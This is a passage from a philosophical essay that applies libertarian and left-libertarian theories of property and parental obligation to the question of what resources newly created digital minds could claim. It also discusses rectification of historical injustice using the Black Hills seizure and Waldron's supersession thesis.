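Locke thought potential mattered for a different reason. On Franklin-Hall's reading, he took children's God-given potential for reason as evidence that God intends them to become moral agents, just as seedlings in an orderly garden are evidence that the gardener wants grown plants. This reasoning becomes dangerous if we replace God with the designer of a digital mind, because a company might intend its digital minds never to become moral agents.

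Any exception for persons faces a further objection. Hicks (2015) argues in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism* that libertarians can avoid Okin's conclusion only by requiring an involuntary transfer of property. The mother owned the materials and labour that went into the baby. If the baby owns itself, she has lost something without her consent, and many libertarians hold that nobody may impose such a loss.

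Nozick's castaway suggests an answer. The island's owner loses no right when the castaway stays, because he never had a right to expel him. Similarly, someone who owns an egg, or a computer and some code, may never have had a title that covered any person who develops from them, so nothing is transferred when that person comes to exist. But a theorist who gives this answer accepts a limit on titles that comes from the importance of persons, not from any past transaction. He then needs to explain why that importance prevents anyone from owning a person but never requires anyone to support one.

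Nozick seems to have accepted the exception. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he considered parents who have a child to produce a slave whose life would be better than never existing. He wrote that the parents still do not own the child, because "Once the child exists, it has certain rights that must be respected". Desyllas has some grounds for complaining that Nozick never explained why. But this reply suits designed minds better than the other replies do, because it does not depend on what the maker understood, used or intended. If digital minds and humans have equal moral status, it would protect both.

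Unlike a digital mind, a baby comes with a body, and self-ownership gives it rights over that body, even though its mother's food went into making it. A digital mind can move between machines, so it might own its code and memories without owning any processor. It could then have no hardware to run on, even if nobody else owned it.

### Rothbard's parent, who may let the baby starve

Murray Rothbard held that a baby owns itself from birth, because it is then a separate being and a potential adult. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, reprinted by Mises Daily as *Children and Rights*, he concluded that parents may not kill or mutilate their child, but that the law may not make them feed it. He thought people have rights only against interference, so forcing a parent to provide food would violate the parent's rights. A parent therefore "should have the legal right not to feed the child".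 Rothbard left open whether a parent who refuses to do so acts immorally.

Rothbard considered two reasons why parents might have a legal duty to support their child: the child is helpless, and they created it. He replied that one person's need never imposes an enforceable duty on anyone else, and that helplessness cannot explain why the duty should fall on the parents. Creation does explain this, but he thought that basing the duty on it had unacceptable consequences. Neither a woman pregnant by rape, who did not choose to create the child, nor a stepparent would owe the child anything. Parents would have to support even a healthy adult child for ever, since they never stop being his creators. Rothbard also asked whether a scientist who created human life in a laboratory would have to keep it alive, and how much of his time and money he would have to spend on it.

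Rothbard expected neglect to be rare, because parents could sell their rights over an unwanted child in what he called a "flourishing free market in children". The buyer would acquire the rights of a guardian, not those of a slave-owner, and the child could run away at any age. But a newborn cannot run away, and under Rothbard's rules its parents have no duty to save it. If they neither feed it nor sell it, they may still keep out people who would save it, because a neighbour who came in with milk would be trespassing.

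Other libertarians have rejected his conclusion. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Parental Rights and the Obligation to Care* (2015) calls this way of thinking misguided and its survival among libertarians regrettable. *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle* traces the mistake to Rothbard's poor analysis of guardianship. If guardians have duties as well as rights, parents who want to keep the rights must accept the duties. This would help a baby whose parents take it home, but not one whose parents refuse from the start to be its guardians.

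### Creating someone who needs help

Desyllas (2025), in *What Is The Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations?*, argues that parents owe support because they have put someone in danger. A pilot who parachutes out of a plane on a whim, leaving the passengers to crash, violates their rights even though he never touches them. Someone who accidentally starts a fire must try to rescue the people in the building. Likewise, parents do no wrong by having a child, but because their child will die without care, they must prevent that death.

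This principle answers several of Rothbard's questions. The duty ends when the child can look after itself, because the danger has passed. A stranger who pulls a child from a burning wreck did not create the danger, so he need not raise the child. The laboratory scientist has the same duty as a parent. It remains unclear how much a creator must spend, and a woman pregnant by rape still has no duty under the principle.

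Some libertarians reply that parents have already given the child the enormous benefit of life. Desyllas answers that if a host takes you up in his plane, gives you a million dollars and then jumps out, knowing you can't fly, the gift does not excuse him. The comparison is imperfect, because you were safe on the ground before the flight, while the child did not exist before conception. If people have a duty to support only those they have made worse off, the parents may have no duty to support the child.

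Kant's account of parental duty does not require the child to show that it would have been better off unborn. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that parents bring a person into the world on their own initiative and without that person's consent, and therefore owe it to the child to make it content with its condition as far as they can. They may not destroy the child as though it were something they had manufactured, or abandon it to chance. The child's claim depends only on its parents having chosen to create someone with needs.

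*Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) interprets this duty as an ad hoc attempt to compensate for the guilt of having created a person who needs happiness. On that reading, Kant's reasoning implies a case against having children, which he avoids only through his beliefs about purpose in nature. But an innocent act can also create a duty, as borrowing a book creates a duty to return it, so parents can owe their children support without having done anything wrong.

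Locke also held that children have a right to maintenance from their parents, including comforts that the parents could afford. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he gave mothers "an equal title" to parental authority and made both parents responsible for feeding and educating the child. But Nozick noticed that by denying that parents really make their children, Locke had ruled out the obvious explanation for why the law of nature should require parents, rather than anyone else, to support them. Locke could answer only that God had given parents the task.

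Locke's denial does not apply to a company that builds a digital mind, since nobody doubts that the company made it. Kant's principle applies directly, because engineers run a new mind on purpose, whereas parents may conceive by accident. Unlike parents, engineers also decide what the mind will need. A company could therefore make a mind that was content with very little, or content only when serving the company, and then claim to have done everything Kant asked. Nozick's remark about the child bred as a slave would still rule out owning such a mind, but it leaves open whether the company may design a person to want so little.

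### Spafford's unowned children

Spafford gives children a claim on people who had no part in creating them. On this theory, a person comes to own herself by asserting that she does, which requires language and some understanding of ownership. A baby has neither, so nobody owns its body. Its parents cannot acquire it, because they would then have the right to forbid the child to put food into its own mouth, which would leave the child worse off than Spafford's proviso allows.

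On Spafford's theory, a baby's unowned body is still protected, because everyone has distributive claims over unowned things. A child may object to any use of the world, including of its own body, that leaves it worse off than others through no fault of its own. Since a baby cannot be at fault in the relevant way, this rules out nearly everything we would call abuse. The theory also explains why parents may dress a baby without its permission, which would be puzzling if the baby had an adult's rights over its body.

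Spafford's protection for babies comes from an egalitarian principle, not from any history of acquisition, so right-libertarians cannot adopt it and keep their other conclusions. Digital minds of equal status would also have equal claims over everything unowned. Since Spafford thinks almost nothing external is owned, those claims would cover nearly all the world's resources.

A digital mind might also become a self-owner much sooner than a baby. If it really understood what ownership was, it could assert its self-ownership within a second of starting. But its engineers could train it never to do so, and on Spafford's account it would then lack self-ownership rights but keep its distributive claims. Parents have no comparable way to stop a child from asserting self-ownership.

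Steiner's theory similarly implies that children are not right-holders, because he thinks a right-holder must be able to enforce or waive a right. This implication is acknowledged in a note in the version from Bleeding Heart Libertarians. A digital mind that was already a moral agent could claim its share of the global fund at once, while a human baby would have to wait until it grew up. If babies have claims of their own, those claims cannot come from an ability to demand things.

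### Three answers for the child and the digital mind

We can say that a newborn has no claim on anyone, a claim on whoever created it, or a claim on everyone.

If a newborn has no claim on anyone, then neither existing holders nor the companies that create digital minds owe those minds anything. A company could run a mind for an afternoon and then let its power fail. Rothbard accepted the corresponding result for children. Most people reject it because the baby had no chance to provide for itself, and feeding it is a small burden on its parents compared with the loss of its life. Anyone who rejects the result for children but accepts it for digital minds has to find a relevant difference between them.

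If a newborn's claim is **a claim on its creator**, holders who never make a digital mind keep everything they have, and those who made 792 billion minds bear the cost of supporting them. This answer is the most attractive one for existing holders, and it is historical because it depends on who did what. It entitles the mind to support but not to an equal share of the world. But it fails when no creator can pay, as with the orphan to whom Malthus denied any right to food, because few people think such a baby may be left to starve.

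So most people must also accept, at least as a last resort, **a claim on everyone**. In *Kant and Dependency Relations*, Varden (2006) argues from Kant that the state may redistribute resources to secure the rights of dependents, including children and the poor, as a matter of right and not charity. The claim might cover only food and care, or electricity and storage for a digital mind, whereas Spafford's principle would aim at equality. Most countries already combine it with the claim on creators, by making parents pay and placing orphans in public care. This leaves open how creators and society should divide the costs, but property holders who would refuse to support an abandoned digital mind must explain how it differs from an abandoned child.

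He might say that babies are helpless. Many digital minds would not be, since a new one might write software or give legal advice within minutes. A mind that could support itself would need less help than any child. But some minds might have no skill that anyone would pay for, and others might have no machine to work on. We also do not think that severely disabled adults lose their claim because their helplessness is permanent. Helplessness therefore distinguishes babies only from digital minds that can support themselves.

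Or he might say that a baby has a place in a family. Its relatives usually love it, and feeding it is part of a relationship they value. This is a good reason for parents, rather than officials, to care for it. But it cannot be why the baby has a claim, because a foundling with no family has at least as strong a claim as a child with a large one.

Digital minds may be made for profit, and this seems to strengthen their claim to support. Farmers have often had children partly to get help with the work, and nobody thinks those children could be left to starve after a bad harvest. If purpose matters at all, a company that expects to gain from a mind has less excuse for refusing to support it. People who already own property and get none of the profit can reasonably ask the company to pay first.

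The most serious difference between digital minds and newborn children is how many there could be. About 130 million babies are born each year, so 792 billion digital minds would equal about 6,000 years of births at that rate. Each human birth takes nine months of pregnancy, and most children eventually produce more than they consumed. A company could copy a mind a million times in a day, and the copies might never be able to support themselves. This is a strong reason to limit how many minds anyone may create, and it could reduce what each is entitled to when there is not enough for all, but it does not justify denying that the first one has a claim. If human births rose a hundredfold, governments would probably urge people to have fewer children and might have to spend less on each, but it would be wrong to let the extra babies starve while other people had plenty.

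## Who pays when someone creates a new person

Even if creators must pay first and everyone else only as a last resort, we still need to know how much a new person can claim and how much everyone else could lose. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) answer both questions with numbers in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*. As left-libertarians, they think a newcomer has a right to an equal share of the world's natural resources, not just to food and care. Existing holders could therefore lose more under their theory than under a duty to relieve need.

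### Equal shares, and who can claim one

Under Steiner and Vallentyne's theory, anyone may use or claim an unowned thing without permission, but a person who takes more than an equal share of the value must compensate those who end up with less. Other people can demand this compensation but cannot veto the claim, whereas they could veto it if everyone owned the world jointly.

Nobody made the land, the oil or the air. In *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice*, Tideman and Vallentyne (2001) argue that being the first to claim such resources gives no one a "special entitlement to a greater share". They hold that appropriators owe rent, at the price that supply and demand would set for the rights they claim. They also argue that a first-comer who defends his ownership as efficient can claim at most the gain over the next best arrangement, which is nothing in Cohen's wheat example.

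Steiner and Vallentyne call their condition the Egalitarian Proviso. It permits someone to use or appropriate an unowned resource if and only if doing so harms nobody whose initial opportunity to use resources over a lifetime is less than equally valuable. They first consider a weaker condition, which requires only that everyone else have a decent share, enough for a minimally adequate life. They think this is too weak because someone could lay waste to a world rich enough to give everybody a wonderful life and still satisfy it by leaving everybody enough for a decent one.

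"Resources" here can mean natural resources, everything outside people's bodies, or everything including bodies and talents. On the last reading, someone with bad kidneys has a right to extra land or money, but never to another person's kidney. On that reading, a fast and talented digital mind would also get less land than a human, because its speed and talents count toward its share. Steiner and Vallentyne mostly count only natural resources.

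A being can claim a share only if it can have rights, and theories of rights differ on which beings can. On choice-based theories, rights protect the ability to choose, so young children and lower animals have none. On interest-based theories, rights protect interests, which on most views only beings with feelings have. Children and many animals then have rights, and people who will exist later may have them too, since what we do now can affect their interests. According to Steiner and Vallentyne, libertarians have always relied on the choice-based theory, because rights that protected only interests would let others force a man to stop smoking for his own good.

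Vallentyne has proposed a combined theory in which rights protect both choices and interests, but choices take priority. On this theory, pushing a woman out of the way of a lorry she has not seen does not violate her rights, because it serves her interests and she has not objected. It would violate them if she had freely and knowingly refused to be pushed. We can apply the three theories to a baby and to two kinds of program.

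| Being | Choice-based | Interest-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baby | No rights | Rights | Rights |
| Program that chooses but feels nothing | Rights | Probably no rights | Rights |
| Program that feels but cannot make reasoned choices | No rights | Rights | Rights |

An existing holder who uses the choice-based theory to exclude a program that can feel but not choose must also exclude babies. Steiner and Vallentyne leave the disagreement open. For simplicity, they assume that everyone who claims a share comes into existence as an adult. This assumption is very artificial for human beings but roughly true of a digital mind started from finished code.

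### Ninety units and sixty units

Suppose ten people share a world whose natural resources are worth 90 units, so each may hold nine. If twenty more people appear, an equal share falls to three units, and each of the first ten must give up six or pay compensation for them. In general, if resources are worth V and m newcomers join n people, the equal share falls from V/n to V/(n + m). The first ten did nothing wrong by holding nine units each, but their ownership of six of those units was conditional from the start.

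The philosopher Axel Gosseries has tentatively suggested that justice holds between generations as groups. If there were only two generations, the first could use up half of the world's resources, however many people came later. If humans counted as the first generation and digital minds as the second, humanity would keep half of everything instead of 1%. Steiner and Vallentyne reply that claims of justice belong to individuals, so if ten people come first and twenty later, the first ten may use up only a third.

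In another of their examples, two people share 60 units and each has a right to 30. If a third person was always going to arrive naturally, each of the three has a right to 20. But if one of the two deliberately creates the third, all 30 of the creator's units go to the new person, and the bystander keeps 30.

The bystander keeps 30 units because each person has a right to an equal initial share, not to an equal share at every later moment. Suppose the creator had burned 20 of his 30 units instead of creating anyone. He could not then ask to divide the remaining 40 equally. That would give him ten of the bystander's units, though the bystander had burned nothing, and he could burn those too and ask again. Steiner and Vallentyne treat creating a person as another way of using up one's own share.

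The 90-unit example is consistent with this. The twenty newcomers had not yet had an initial share, and none of the first ten had chosen to create them, so there was no one in particular to charge. A new person gets 30 units with a creator and only 20 without one because a created person has a right to the same initial share as the other two, which was 30.

Creators have duties to bystanders as well as to the people they create. Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, argues that the only special duty procreators owe their offspring is to give them a life worth living, which is less than Kant asked of parents. They also have a duty to other people to ensure that their offspring don't violate those people's rights or reduce what equality entitles those people to. The new person's right to an equal share is separate from these special duties, and having a creator does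 not weaken it. Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar principle about moral status, that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same status however each came into existence.

### One creator and fifty-eight minds

Steiner and Vallentyne consider only one creator who adds one person. Suppose instead that one of the two people creates 58 digital minds. If he divides his 30 units among them, each gets about 0.52, while the bystander still has 30. If each digital mind has a right to the same 30 units the first two people started with, they need 1,740 units in total, but the world contains only 60.

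Steiner and Vallentyne hold that everyone else must provide the newcomers' fair shares "if (but only if) procreators cannot be made to do so". They do not discuss what should happen when everyone together cannot provide full shares. The natural answer is to divide what exists equally among those who have not used up their own share. The bystander and the 58 minds would then each get 60/59 units, or about 1.02.

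| What happens | Bystander | Creator | Each newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody arrives | 30 | 30 | – |
| One person arrives by nature | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The creator makes one person | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The creator makes 58 minds and only he pays | 30 | 0 | 0.52 |
| The creator makes 58 minds and the bystander must help | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Fifty-eight minds arrive by nature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the minds had arrived by nature, the bystander would have had one unit. Making the creator give up everything he has therefore leaves the bystander about 0.02 units better off, but the bystander still loses almost 29. The result is much the same on a larger scale. Suppose 8 billion humans hold 100 units each, and one in every hundred helps to create 792 billion digital minds. If those 80 million people gave up everything, each mind would get about a hundredth of a unit. If the other humans then had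 to share equally with the minds, they would fall from 100 units each to just over one.

A bystander who has to support digital minds because their creator is bankrupt can fairly complain. Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, observes that those who want parents to bear the whole cost of children must regard such help as an injustice to non-parents, which we accept to avoid a greater injustice to children. But the creator committed the injustice, and the minds had no more say in it than the bystander did. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that people do not lose their right to a fair share because their procreators failed to provide it. So the bystander must pay, and although he has a claim against the creator, he cannot collect on it.

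A society whose policies add new people may have to pay for them before the rest of the world does. Olsaretti reports an example from Rawls of two peoples who start with equal resources and populations. One adopts policies that lead to small families and greater wealth, while the other encourages large families and ends up poorer. Rawls thought it would be unjust to make the richer people pay for the other's choice. By the same reasoning, a country that licensed the mass creation of digital minds should support them before other countries have to. This protects foreigners better than it protects the country's own citizens, many of whom may have opposed the policy.

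### A bond posted before creation

Holding creators liable after the fact fails because a creator can end up owing more than he has. Shulman and Bostrom ask what societies would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that governments would restrict the practice, since people who made many children they could not support would soon bankrupt any welfare system. A government might require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or it might allocate permits by quota. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that can reproduce as easily.

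If the bond were 30 units per mind, the creator in our example could afford to make only one, and the other 57 would never exist. The bystander and the one mind would have 30 units each. This would wrong none of the 57. As Steiner and Vallentyne point out, a merely possible person has no rights that anyone could violate by not creating her, however wonderful her life would have been.

Shulman and Bostrom's bond covers only needs, however, and an equal share may be worth far more. Suppose each mind could live decently on half a unit. The creator could then post a bond for all 58 out of his own 30 units, with one unit to spare. Each mind would have half a unit while the bystander had 30. On Steiner and Vallentyne's view, each would still have a claim to an equal share, and meeting those claims would again leave the bystander with about one unit. A libertarian who recognises claims of need but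 not equal claims to natural resources can accept the smaller bond. Anyone who accepts the Egalitarian Proviso needs a bond that covers equal shares to protect the bystander from this loss.

Even the larger bond doesn't have to stop a population from growing. The legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman, whom Olsaretti quotes, imagined a spaceship that brings a million people to a new world with a million grains of manna, his stand-in for material resources. He thought they could have two million children if they invested the manna so that it grew to two million grains by the time the children came of age. Steiner and Vallentyne also let people make up for natural resources with things they have produced. A creator who first produced goods worth 1,710 units could add his own 30 units and fund all 58 minds.

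Requiring makers of digital minds to post a bond raises the question of whether poor humans should have to post one before having children. John Stuart Mill came close to accepting such a requirement when he wrote in *On Liberty* that laws forbidding couples to marry unless they can show they have the means to support a family "do not exceed the legitimate powers of the State". Few people would now agree, and a bond equal to a full share of the world's natural resources would prevent many poor people from having any children.

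The garden debris example gives a reason to treat the two cases differently that does not depend on favouring humans. A bond becomes necessary when someone can create claimants much faster than others can provide for them, and it would be necessary for humans too if they could be created that fast. Death also makes a difference, because a human's share becomes available again within a century or so, whoever should then have it, while a digital mind might keep its share for thousands of years.

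A bond cannot help when nobody knows that a new person is about to exist. A company might train a system without realising that it would have interests of its own, and so post no bond. Steiner and Vallentyne exclude people created unintentionally from their argument, so it does not determine who should pay in such a case.

### Should creators bear the whole cost?

The political philosopher Eric Rakowski thinks parents should bear the burden of providing for their children, whether they had them by choice or through carelessness. In a passage quoted in Elford's *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (2023), he writes that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". He asks by what right two people can force everyone else to settle for less than a fair share. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams also hold that, ideally, resources for a child should come only from its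 parents' share. But they accept that when a child benefits other people, the parents' decision may not leave those people worse off overall.

Elford thinks that this position conflates the idea that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own with the idea that people have claims against others who impose costs on them. In the 60-unit example, if both people share the cost of the newcomer, all three have 20. Nobody is worse off than anybody else, so the bystander has no complaint under the first idea. He can object only under the second, because someone else's choice reduced his share from 30 to 20.

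A general right against such losses would be hard to defend, since it would cover losses from ordinary competition. The bystander has a better case because he is losing part of a share he had a right to. But he and the creator disagree about whether his right to 30 units was unconditional or lasted only until someone else came to exist.

A creator's choice to make a new person does not settle how much he should pay. Elford cites Olsaretti's case of a motorcyclist who injures herself by riding recklessly. We can agree that she is responsible for the crash and still disagree about whether to leave her by the roadside or take her to hospital and charge her for it, how much to charge, and whether passers-by may take her motorcycle. Likewise, two people could agree that a company is responsible for running a digital mind but disagree about whether it owes the mind a year's electricity or 30 units.

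Olsaretti rejects the view that parents should bear the whole cost, for two reasons. First, it leaves citizens with too few duties to one another. If each person's fair share is a debt owed by that person's own parents, then people without children ideally owe nothing to other people's children, including those not yet born. Olsaretti illustrates this by adding a generation to the 60-unit example. If the new person also has a child, equal sharing leaves all four people with 15 units each. If parents alone must provide their children's shares, the childless bystander and the youngest person have 30 each, while the youngest person's parent and grandparent have nothing.

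She adds that, on this view, environmentalists who compare having children to extravagant consumption would have to excuse extravagant consumption by anyone childless. Steiner and Vallentyne can partly answer this, because their proviso limits a childless person to his own 30 units, though he may use up all 30 and leave none for others.

Olsaretti's second reason concerns the baseline. Most of what people share in a modern economy comes from cooperation rather than raw land or ore, and that cooperation continues only because people keep having children. When non-parents complain that an additional child has reduced their share, they are usually comparing their position with one where other people's children already support them. Olsaretti thinks the fair comparison is with one where they get neither the benefits nor the costs of other people's children. Against that baseline, parents would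 rarely make them worse off.

This is a strong objection to Rakowski's position when it comes to wages, goods and pensions. It has less force against the bystander in the original example, as Olsaretti recognises, because his 30 units existed before anyone had a child. Human holders could use the same argument to defend their share of the earth's land and minerals against digital minds, but not to defend income that depends on the minds' own work.

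### Should those who profit share the cost?

People who want society to share the cost of children often argue that children benefit everyone. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti, in *Children or Migrants as Public Goods?*, quote the economist Nancy Folbre, who points out that employers profit from productive workers and that the elderly benefit from taxes the young pay. On this argument, people without children who receive these benefits should share the cost of raising children. Olsaretti sees some merit in it, but in *Children as Public Goods?* (2013) she prefers an argument about "socialised goods". A state pension, for example, takes part of what grown children earn and gives it to all elderly people, whether or not they raised children. If the state shares the benefits of children in this way, justice to parents may require it to share the costs too.

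Digital minds could also benefit many people who did not create them. Employers would hire them, customers would pay lower prices, and governments could tax their earnings. Their creators might therefore have a similar claim for help with the costs. But a company that rents out digital minds can charge for their work, whereas parents cannot charge their child's employer. The company's customers have already paid for the benefit, so the company has a much weaker claim than a parent.

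The claim would be stronger if digital minds owned themselves and kept their wages, because the company would then gain no more from their work than parents gain from their children's. The minds might repay the cost themselves. Elford mentions a similar view about children, which the philosopher Patrick Tomlin has discussed. This could work for minds that earned well, but each would begin life in debt for something it never asked for.

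Nozick would have objected to the whole argument. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining everyone for a day. He denied that a man who has enjoyed listening from his window must therefore give up a day of his own. The objection protects someone who happens to live in a town made richer by digital minds, but hardly a shareholder who sought that benefit by buying into the company that created them.

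Even if the argument from benefits succeeds, it cannot require existing holders to give up as much as the claim to equal shares could. Suppose the work of the 58 minds raises the bystander's holdings from 30 units to 45. He might have to contribute up to 15. If he had to contribute more, he would be worse off than if the minds had never existed, so it would no longer make sense to say he was contributing in return for a benefit. Under the claim to an equal initial share, he could be left with about one unit.

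The two claims would also fall on different people. The owners of data centres and the land beneath them might gain enormously, and would then owe the most under the argument from benefits. A translator whose pay collapsed because digital minds did the work more cheaply would gain little and so owe little. That seems fairer than charging all existing humans the same amount, and it would reach some rich owners whom Rakowski's rule would miss because they had not created anyone.

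Cheap digital workers might also seem to weaken human parents' claims to public support. Bou-Habib and Olsaretti discuss the same worry about migrants. About 254,000 children were born in Australia in 1996. In 2014, when those children turned 18, the country admitted about 125,000 skilled immigrants. Integrating a skilled immigrant probably costs the public less than raising a child to adulthood, so taxpayers might ask why they should support families at all.

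Bou-Habib and Olsaretti reply that the argument from benefits has three versions, and that cheap migration threatens only the one that supports families in order to raise the birth rate. It leaves intact the other two, which appeal to the value of investing in children who will exist anyway and to fairness towards those who raise them. The same should hold if the cheaper workers are digital. A government that could get all the labour it wanted from software would have no reason to pay people to create more minds or more children, but anyone already profiting from either could still owe something towards the cost.

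### What the bystander may keep

Arguments that creators should supply a new person's share usually assume that everyone had a fair share to begin with. Suppose instead that the bystander held 50 of the 60 units and the creator held 10. The creator makes one digital mind and gives it all 10 of his units. Under the Egalitarian Proviso, the bystander already owed the creator 20 units, so he cannot refuse to supply the 20 that the mind still lacks on the ground that he created nobody. The bystander and the mind then have 30 units each.

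A right-libertarian could make creators liable without accepting the Egalitarian Proviso. The bystander would then keep 50 units, and the mind would get 10. But this approach protects the bystander by denying that the mind has an equal claim to natural resources. Steiner and Vallentyne protect him while still granting the mind that claim.

This way of protecting an existing holder works only if creators pay before they create, and it protects at most an equal share of natural resources plus what the holder has made or earned. Someone who owns a great deal of land could therefore lose a lot, even if nobody ever created a digital mind. Most people in the poorer half of humanity probably hold less than an equal share. If creators posted a full bond, these people would lose nothing to digital minds and could still claim what larger landowners owe them.

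## Inherited land that was once taken by force

If a landowner rejects equal shares and bases their claim on how the land was acquired, that claim depends on the land having been acquired justly. On the entitlement theory, someone who buys a stolen farm in good faith from the thief's grandson has paid for something the seller did not own. Much of the world's land was at some point taken through conquest, fraud or a broken treaty, though the records are seldom as good as they are for the Black Hills of South Dakota.

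### The Black Hills

In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States set aside the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. No later treaty could give up any of this land unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 judgment recounts what happened next. An army expedition confirmed in 1874 that the hills held gold. Soldiers at first kept prospectors out, but in November 1875 President Grant secretly told the army to stop. That year, government negotiators offered $6 million for the hills, but the Sioux leaders refused to sell for less than $70 million.

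Congress then used hunger to get the land. Sioux who surrendered to the army in the war of 1876 lost their weapons and horses and depended on government rations. Congress voted to end those rations unless the Sioux gave up the hills. Only 10% of the adult men signed the resulting "agreement", but Congress enacted its terms in February 1877. Locke's objection to owners who exploit hunger would have applied even if every man had signed.

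The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special act in 1920, and they lost their first case in 1942. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that the United States had taken the Black Hills and owed just compensation. The award was roughly $105 million, made up of the land's 1877 market value of $17.1 million plus interest at 5% a year, the rate the U.S. Court of Claims had set in *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979).

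The Sioux refused the money, and the government holds it in trust. PBS (2011) put the fund at $1.3 billion, while unemployment on the Pine Ridge Reservation was above 80%. Nauman reports in *Black Hills still not for sale* that the president of the Oglala Sioux later opposed a journalist's request to publish the balance because he saw it as an underhanded way to make the tribe implicitly accept the award. He said the Sioux would never sell their holy lands for money.

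The refusal is consistent with a historical theory of justice. The courts treated the seizure as a compulsory purchase for which the buyer had not properly paid. But on Nozick's theory, a thing changes owners by consent, so someone who takes it by force does not become its owner by paying a fair price a century later.

In March 2026, the U.S. Forest Service and Sioux leaders signed an agreement to jointly look after more than 13,000 acres of the Black Hills (Bull, 2026, *Environmental stewardship*). By June, all nine tribes in South Dakota had voted to develop a federal bill to return land (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*). The land covers about 1.2 million acres, all federally managed, according to Native News Online. The proposal was still an early draft that excluded private land and did not settle the treaty claims, according to a press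 release from NDN Collective, an Indigenous-led organisation that supports it (*All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation To Return*).

### What would have happened otherwise

Nozick's principle of rectification relies on an estimate of what people would now hold if the injustice had never occurred. If several outcomes were possible, he suggested weighing them by their probabilities. Where present holdings differ from the estimate, some holders must transfer property to others.

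Estimates vary enormously even for the Black Hills, which should be an easy case because there was one main seizure, on a known date, from a nation that still exists. The table shows three prices from the court's account, with interest added at 5% a year for the 103 years to 1980.

| Price in the 1870s | With simple interest | With compound interest |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million (the government's offer) | $37 million | $0.9 billion |
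| $17.1 million (the courts' valuation) | $105 million | $2.6 billion |
| $70 million (the least the Sioux leaders would accept) | $431 million | $10.7 billion |

The largest figure is nearly 290 times the smallest, and all six assume a sale. If the United States had kept its promise, the Sioux might have leased out the gold fields, sold them later, or left the gold in the ground. More research would not show which they would have done, because that depends on decisions nobody had the chance to make. Later generations would have made their own choices too, and with only three plausible choices in each generation, five generations produce 243 possible histories.

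The seizure also affected who was born. Without it, different people would have met and had children, so hardly any Sioux now alive would exist. This is the non-identity problem again: living Sioux cannot easily say that they would have been better off without the seizure. According to *Rectification and Historic Injustice*, a survey of libertarian views, a straightforward appeal to how much better off the descendants would have been is typically a "non-starter" for libertarians, and others object to it too.

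Descendants can avoid this comparison by arguing that they inherited the right to collect an unpaid debt, just as they might have inherited a house. Or the Sioux Nation can claim in its own name, since it signed the treaty and still exists. The nation's claim seems more secure, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone can inherit a dead person's claims. Followers of Nozick might object that there are "only individual people". But they presumably accept that a company can own land for two hundred years while its shareholders change, so they would have to explain why a nation cannot.

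Nozick knew that people often lack the historical information needed to apply his principle. At the end of his chapter on distributive justice (pages 230–231), he suggested that a patterned principle might serve as a "rough rule of thumb" for rectification. If victims of injustice generally do worse than they otherwise would, and the worst-off group is most likely to contain victims or their descendants, then a society might come close to rectifying its past by making that group as well off as possible.

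This is very similar to the principle of Rawls that Nozick attacks in much of the chapter. Nozick said that the example might well be implausible, and that introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far. But he also conceded that nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that rectification could not justify the scheme. This is hardly ever clear in a country with a history like that of the United States. A wealthy American who cites Nozick against a tax to help the poor is therefore making a stronger claim than Nozick did.

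A digital mind could not easily use the same rule of thumb. It might well belong to the worst-off group, but the rule favours that group only because its members are likely to be owed something for past wrongs, and a newly created mind has no wronged ancestors. The rule would therefore support payments to poor humans but not to equally poor digital minds, without assuming that humans matter more. This would change if companies ran digital minds against their will and kept the minds' earnings, because those minds would then be victims themselves.

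### Waldron on superseded injustice

An existing holder might admit that his land was stolen but argue that keeping it is no longer unjust. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron 2004) defends this possibility with a variation on the example of the last water hole. Several groups live on a plain, and each has a water hole. Out of greed, group F forces group G to share its hole, while keeping its own to itself. Then a drought dries up every hole except G's. F's use of G's hole was unjust before the drought, but justice now requires G to allow it, because G would have had to share the water even if F had never attacked.

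In a harder version of the case, F's people are stranded partly because of their own aggression, since they could have walked to another waterhole if they had stayed at home. Waldron replies that their small children did nothing wrong and might die on the journey. A wrong can therefore create circumstances that help to make its results just.

Waldron developed the argument using the case of New Zealand, where his ancestors were settlers. The British acquired 34 million acres of the South Island from the Ngai Tahu, a Maori tribe, for just over £14,750, about a tenth of an old penny per acre. Since 1840 the country's population has grown about twentyfold, and farming and cities have transformed how people use the land. Waldron finds it incredible that justice should still require the land distribution of 1840.

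Waldron holds that the passage of time alone does not supersede an injustice. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes his warning that although supersession is possible, "it does not follow that it always happens". Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron has shown only that supersession is possible in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions.

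The main reply distinguishes giving back what someone took from making up for having taken it. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* accepts that changed circumstances may defeat a claim to restitution, but argues that a claim to reparation survives. F may drink from G's hole during the drought, but F still owes G for the water it took by force beforehand. Waldron himself treats compensation as a separate question and allows that at least symbolic compensation may be due. I think the reply is right and that symbolic compensation is too little when the wrong was large. A holder might then keep a stolen field and still owe much of what it was worth.

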